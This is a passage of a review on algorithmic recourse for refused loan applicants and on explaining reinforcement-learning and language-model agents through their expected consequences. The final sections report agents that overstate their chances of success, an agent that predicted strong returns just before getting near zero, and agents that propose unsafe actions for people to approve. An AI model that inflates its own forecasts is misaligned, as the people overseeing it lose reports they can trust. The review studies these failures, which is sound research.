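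The researchers had made the effect easier to change than the cause, so the two other methods always recommended changing the effect. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence of how often advice would fail in practice. But commits really are easier to get than degrees, and the experiments show what happens when an algorithm looking for the easiest change finds one that alters only the effect.

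### Advice and the lender's mistakes

Even advice that makes people more likely to repay can increase a model's error rate. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, compare the share of wrong decisions with and without recourse in two extreme cases. When people change their features, their chance of repayment changes to match the new features in the compliant case and stays the same in the defiant case. Fokkema and colleagues avoid calling the defiant case "gaming" because people may follow the advice in good faith and still not improve.

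Take a lender with the best possible model, which refuses everyone with less than a 50% chance of repaying. Let s be the share of all applicants whom it refuses and who then follow its advice, and let q be the share of those people who would have repaid anyway. The cheapest advice takes them exactly to the threshold, where the lender approves them and the chance of repayment is 50%. The error rate then rises by

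- s × (½ − q) in the compliant case, and
- s × (1 − 2q) in the defiant case.

Both are positive, because the lender refuses only people with a chance of repaying below one half. In a simulated example where everyone follows the advice, the error rate rises from about 12% to 31% in the compliant case and to 50% in the defiant one.

Fokkema and colleagues call recourse harmful whenever it raises the error rate, which is a narrow definition of harm. Suppose 100 refused applicants each had a 10% chance of repaying, and following the advice raises it to 50% and gets them all approved. The lender's errors rise from 10 wrong refusals to 50 wrong approvals. But 50 people now have loans that they repay, while the other 50 have defaulted. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a default is for the borrower and the lender, which an error rate doesn't measure.

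The result also depends on the advice taking applicants only as far as the decision threshold. An adviser who uses improvement-focused recourse can instead require a 95% chance of repayment, which leaves far fewer mistakes. Fokkema and colleagues point out that counterfactual methods designed to give realistic or robust advice mostly ignore the chance of a good outcome, so they avoid the problem only by luck.

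A lender that expects people to act on its advice can raise its threshold in advance, for example from 225,000 to 250,000 if applicants can usually raise their scores by 25,000 points. In both the defiant and the compliant case, the same people get loans as before, but some of them have to raise their scores first. In the defiant case, the lender makes the same number of mistakes as before. In the compliant case, those who had to raise their scores are now more likely to repay, and Fokkema and colleagues count this as the one case in their analysis where recourse has an advantage.

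In their experiments with a US census dataset, the average error rate rose in 28 of 30 combinations of model and advice method, though some of the increases were within the margin of error. One small neural network's error rate rose from 16% to 38%. In the clearest exception, the error rate of gradient boosted trees fell from 15% to 5%. On a credit dataset, the results were too noisy to show whether the error rate rose. The theory applies only to fairly accurate models, and several of the credit models did worse than approving everyone. Nobody in these datasets had acted on any advice, so the researchers used another model to estimate the outcomes if they had.

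### Advising without a known causal model

Causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse both require causal knowledge that lenders rarely have. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee that it will work for a particular person without knowing the true causal equations. They also prove that no amount of data, even from randomized experiments, is enough to confirm those equations.

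An invented example shows why. A trial gives some people who earn $75,000 a raise to $85,000. Among those who don't get the raise, half have $25,000 in the bank and half have $27,000. Among those who do, half have $26,000 and half have $28,000. If the people with less savings stay behind after a raise, the refused applicant would reach $26,000 and score 215,000, which isn't enough. If the raise instead lets them clear a debt and overtake the others, she would reach $28,000 and get the loan. The trial's results would be the same in both cases, because researchers observe each person either with the raise or without it.

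Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore settle for a high probability of success. One of their methods averages over many possible equations and adds a safety margin. Another estimates the average effect of an action on people who match the applicant on the features the action can't change. They tested both on simulated loan applicants with seven features, including income, education and savings. The table shows how often the advice led to approval under three types of lending model.

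| Basis of the advice | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fitted linear equation per feature | 19% | 80% | 94% |
| One fitted flexible equation per feature | 41% | 87% | 92% |
| Average over many possible equations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 95% | 100% |

The averages made the advice more reliable, but usually somewhat harder to carry out. Every method started from the correct diagram of which features affect which, and the simulation had no hidden common causes. So the table shows how to handle unknown equations, but a lender with the wrong diagram could do much worse. The table also measures whether applicants were approved, not whether they repaid their loans.

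Plečko and colleagues object to a different assumption, that everything unrecorded about a person stays the same until she reapplies. They describe a student who fails an exam, is advised to attend office hours, and retakes the exam two weeks later. Her ability is much the same, but she may have slept better or be under more stress. Her second result depends on these changes as well as the advice, so even someone who knew the equations perfectly couldn't be sure of it in advance.

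The proposed solution is to collect records of the same people before and after they act. In the raise example, these records would show whether people with small balances tend to stay behind or overtake the others. An analyst with ordinary data has to assume how closely a person's two results are linked, but before-and-after records let her estimate the link, test whether the assumed form fits, and use a more flexible method if it doesn't.

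An adviser who goes back to counterfactual explanations still faces the difficulty. Karimi and colleagues' condition on these explanations shows that anyone who uses one as advice is assuming that the changed features don't affect the others. That assumption is a causal claim, and it is often false. König and colleagues (2022) conclude that guiding action without causal knowledge is impossible.

Even a company that can't write down a single equation may know that commits reflect skill but don't create it, and it can use this partial knowledge to leave commits out of its advice. The advice could still fail, but it would avoid the most obvious problem, which is that applicants make more commits without becoming more skilled.

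### What real people have done

All of these results come from proofs and simulations in which applicants follow the advice. There is very little evidence about real people who received such advice, acted on it and applied again. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) lists reliable evaluation data among the requirements for using causal recourse in the real world. It also warns that people who get advice they can't follow may take the blame for a refusal they couldn't reverse.

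In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021) asked 54 people online to imagine being loan officers and rank three explanations by preference in each of 15 cases. Participants ranked a specific action, such as paying off a car loan, first about half the time, a general action, such as reducing debt, 26% of the time, and a plain counterfactual 24% of the time. Preferences varied with the case and with whether the action seemed feasible, though participants didn't have to carry out any of the actions.

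The closest thing to a field test is an experiment in Kenya, where many lenders use phone records to decide who gets a small loan. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, recruited 1,557 people to install an app that recorded their phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they offered weekly payments instead. Some weeks they paid for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text message sent. In other weeks they offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them a certain way based on their phone use, for example as having a high income.

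Participants paid to send texts sent many more, and those paid to call more people during the working day did so. Outgoing texts and calls were easier to change than incoming ones. Gaming the app was at least 2.5 times as easy for the most adept tenth of participants as for the least adept tenth.

When the researchers told some participants how the app made its guesses, the performance of standard models fell by 23% on average. Models designed to rely less on easily changed behaviour fell by about 8%. Sending more texts doesn't make anyone richer, so the experiment measured gaming and offered people no way to improve. The standard models were also poor to begin with, since phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income.

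Borrowers in the region do change their behaviour to get real loans. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was among the five most common reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts. Someone who saves for that reason may become better able to repay, or may withdraw the money as soon as the loan arrives.

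## Explaining a choice by its expected consequences

Anyone advising a rejected applicant has to add a forecast, because the model doesn't contain one. Some AI systems, however, choose an action by estimating what it will lead to, so an explanation of the choice can include the predicted outcome.

### Agents that learn from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and takes an action. The action leads to a new state and brings a reward, a number that can be negative. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards:

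G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because chance affects what happens, agents aim for a high expected return, which is the average return over all possible outcomes. Many agents use a table or network to learn values Q(s, a), which estimate the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. They then take the action with the highest value.

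Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route or a slow one. The robot estimates that the fast route has an 80% chance of an early delivery, worth +10, and a 20% chance of a crash, worth −20. The expected return is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. The slow route always earns 3, so the robot takes the fast one. A feature attribution might show that the robot's position and battery level affected this choice. An explanation by expected consequences would give the chances of an early delivery and a crash.

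### Answering "why not that?"

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes a five-step method for answering a user who expected the agent to do something else. In the example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal in the far corner while avoiding traps, a forest and a monster. The user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up.

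1. Developers train a model of how each action changes the state, unless they already have one.
2. They train classifiers that translate states into terms a person understands, such as "next to the forest", and label results such as reaching the goal or falling into a trap as good or bad.
3. The method turns the user's question into a second policy. It adds a bonus to the value of the actions the user asked about, so that Q_new(s, a) = Q(s, a) + bonus(s, a). The bonus is just large enough to outweigh the agent's own preference, and it fades with distance from the current state.
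4. The method simulates both policies for a set number of steps.
5. It compares the two simulated courses and puts the consequences that occur in only one of them into a sentence template.

Because the bonus fades, the simulated agent gradually returns to its usual policy. The answer therefore describes what would probably happen if the agent tried the user's idea and then went back to that policy.

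This is a forecast under an intervention, which an explanation of the pneumonia model couldn't provide. The agent tried the actions itself during training, so as long as it chose them based only on the recorded state, no hidden common cause distorts what it learned about their effects. But users mostly ask about actions the agent doesn't take, and the training data for a learned model may include few examples of those.

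The simulation can also leave out the most important consequence. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest simulating a single course of events by following the most probable change at every step. The robot's most probable trip on the fast route ends in a delivery, so the explanation would never mention a crash, even though the risk of a crash is the only reason to prefer the slow route. They mention that the simulation could instead keep the whole range of possible courses, which would avoid this omission but be harder to put into words.

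In a pilot survey, 82 people saw pairs of example explanations for the grid and picked the one that better helped them understand the agent. They preferred explanations of the agent's whole strategy to explanations of its next action, and more information to less. Van der Waa and colleagues note that the next action was usually obvious in such a simple grid. The survey measured only preferences, so it doesn't show whether the explanations helped anyone predict the agent's actions or their results.

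### Recording what the agent expected

A value of 4 could stand for an 80% chance of +10 and a 20% chance of −20, or for a certain reward of 4, so the value alone doesn't show which the robot expected. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove that when a problem has more than one optimal policy, nobody can reliably work out from a trained agent's values which future it was aiming for.

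The proof uses an agent that makes two choices, each between up and down. Going up twice or down twice earns 2, and the mixed paths earn 1. The starting position is worth 2 whichever of the two best paths the agent has learned to take, so a user can't tell from that value which path it is. Someone with a simulator could run the agent to see what it does now, but that wouldn't reveal which experiences produced its values.

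Yau and colleagues therefore record the missing information during training. Beside the values Q, they keep a second table H, the belief map, which holds the number of times the agent can expect to reach each state and take each action later on. Whenever training updates Q, it updates H in the same way:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, 1(s, a) counts the current visit, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action with the highest value there. Multiplying each expected number of visits by its reward and adding the results gives Q(s, a) exactly. For the robot, 0.8 deliveries × 10 plus 0.2 crashes × −20 equals 4.

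In a simulated taxi, the belief maps for the two best actions showed different but equally good routes, which the values alone could not show. The maps match the values exactly only when the agent stores both in tables that start at zero. With neural networks, a map is an approximation and could show an intention the agent doesn't have. The maps also have to be part of training from the start, so a company with a finished agent would have to retrain it.

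### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three things that people may want explained about an agent: its behaviour (the action it takes), outcomes (the consequences, such as the return), and predictions (estimates of outcomes, made by the agent or an observer). They use Shapley values to divide each of these among the features of the state, and argue that earlier work using Shapley values on such agents often confused the three and never explained outcomes.

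In their example, a self-driving car reaches a junction where a sign shows an arrow pointing right and a distance of 10 miles. Turning left would lead to the destination by an equally long route. The car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 on arrival, so its return is 8 from this junction and 9 from the next. Suppose the car follows arrows and ignores distances.

| What is explained at the first junction | Arrow | Distance |
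|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: chance of turning right | +0.5 | 0 |
| Outcome: return the car achieves | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction: estimate of that return | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Without the arrow, the car would turn at random, so the arrow raises the chance of a right turn from 50% to 100%. It doesn't change the return, because both routes are equally long. An observer who doesn't know which junction the car has reached would estimate a return of 8.5. The arrow or the distance alone is enough to identify the first junction and lower the estimate to 8, so the two share credit for the 0.5 drop. A passenger who hears only that the arrow decided the turn might wrongly conclude that going left would have made the trip longer.

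A feature can also matter to the outcome but not to the prediction. For example, an agent might be playing noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent who has two marks in a line and is about to complete it. Those two marks get the largest outcome attributions, because the agent needs them to see where to block. Every square gets a prediction attribution of zero, because every game between these players ends in a draw, so seeing the board doesn't change the estimate.

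An attribution for a prediction shows where the estimate came from. Beechey and colleagues say that they don't aim to judge whether the estimate is accurate.

### A faithful explanation with a wrong forecast

Suppose the robot's estimate is wrong and the fast route really leads to a crash 30% of the time. With a crash rate of p, the route is worth

10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

At a 30% crash rate, the fast route's expected value is 1, below the slow route's 3. The robot should switch to the slow route once the crash rate exceeds about 23%.

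The robot's explanation, "I took the fast route because I expect a 20% chance of a crash and a return of 4," is still completely faithful, because the robot did choose the route for that reason. But an owner who relied on it would plan for 20 crashes in 100 trips and get about 30.

Yau and colleagues produced a similar error in blackjack by training one agent on a small, fixed set of past games. Its belief map showed too high a chance of going over 21 after taking another card, which explains why the agent stopped drawing too early. The map was useful to a developer because it showed the mistaken estimate, but a player who took it as a forecast would have made the same mistake.

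A simulator that used the true crash rate would correctly forecast a return of 1, but it would not explain why the robot chose the fast route. That explanation requires the robot's own estimate, whereas someone deciding whether to allow the trip needs the best estimate available.

Stating the 20% lets the owner compare it with what happens, but the comparison needs a reasonably long record. If the true crash rate were 30%, there would still be a 38% chance of two or fewer crashes in ten trips, which would look like confirmation of the 20%.

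### What people learn about explained agents

Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and sorts methods by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of events or a single action. People who debug an agent often need to know its overall goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations reveal that goal.

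Researchers trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. For each of four kinds of explanation, 100 people saw four examples and chose the agent's goal from the list. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Goals identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent playing on from a similar position | 53.0% |
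| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Heatmap of what affected the next action | 22.5% |

The two forward-looking explanations did best, but the agent's own forecast of its rewards was barely useful. People who saw these expected rewards identified the goal of losing a life about half the time, because only that goal has negative rewards, and performed close to chance on the other three. The video may have done best partly because of its format, since the study didn't present the same information in different forms.

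People judged their own understanding poorly. They rated it at 3.56 out of 5 for the videos and 3.50 for the descriptions of the next action, although they were right nearly twice as often with the videos. When they felt very confident about an answer based on the next action, they were right 21% of the time.

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) reports better results in a simpler test. The method trains an extra model for each source of reward or danger while the agent is learning, then simulates the agent's route and the one the user expected. The user then reads, for example, that going down passes near the dangerous blue obstacles. In the test, 81 people saw where the agent went, and most groups also saw an explanation. They then predicted whether the agent would go up or down in two new grids.

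With these explanations, 85.7% of people got both predictions right, compared with 66.7% of those who saw the average Q-values of the two routes, 63.2% of those who saw a heatmap of values and 55.0% of those who saw no explanation. Each group had about 20 people, and only the difference between these explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. The explanations also named the objects to avoid, which was most of what people needed for the task.

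Both experiments tested what people knew about the agent, either its goal or its next move. Neither had people forecast how well the agent would do, so they can't show whether people notice when an agent's expectations are wrong.

### Language model agents

A language model can also act as an agent, for example by browsing websites or writing and running code. Some of these agents predict consequences before they act. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), they commonly propose several actions, use a model to predict the result of each, and pick the one with the best score. One such system, WMA, describes in plain language how each action would change the web page. A user could read these descriptions as an explanation by expected consequences, much like van der Waa and colleagues' contrasts.

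The forecasts are often poor. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier findings that agents choose far better when shown the true result of each action, but can do worse with imagined results than with no simulation. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models as simulators for Diplomacy, a board game in which players move simultaneously. When the model wasn't given the other players' moves, considering more options raised the predicted gain from the chosen move but not the actual gain. The highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high, so an agent is likely to overrate the option it chooses and explains to its user.

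Agents also overrate their chances of completing a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. *ResearchGym* (2026), which had agents attempt real AI research, describes an agent that wrote "Returns should improve substantially" shortly before getting returns near zero.

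Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the robot's problem in language models. The models' decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but the decisions were bad because the estimates were too optimistic. Only some models corrected themselves after failures. Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies and may estimate better. *WMLLM* (2026) addresses the problem in training by having an agent predict the result of each proposed solution and learn partly from the prediction error.

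With a language model, it is also less certain that the agent acted because of what it expected. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tested gpt-oss-20b in a small maze. In three cases, it walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. These cases show that an accurate expectation need not explain an action. The researchers also estimated how far the model's actions departed from the best choice given its apparent beliefs and preferences, and found that this gap shrank after it reasoned in writing. That estimate is rough, since their model of its preferences predicted only 45% of its actions after reasoning.

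Most work on explaining these agents to people still covers only what the agents have already done. *From Features to Actions* found that reviewing the record of an agent's steps could reliably diagnose why a run failed, while attribution methods could not. In failed runs, the agent was 2.7 times as likely to have lost track of the state of its task. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) turns such records into written accounts and has people check them against what happened.

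An explanation of expected consequences would be most useful just before an agent acts, when a person can still stop it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject agents' proposed actions. Those who saw a statement of the combined consequence approved 24% of the unsafe actions, compared with 33% for those who saw the same facts as a log. This difference could be due to chance.
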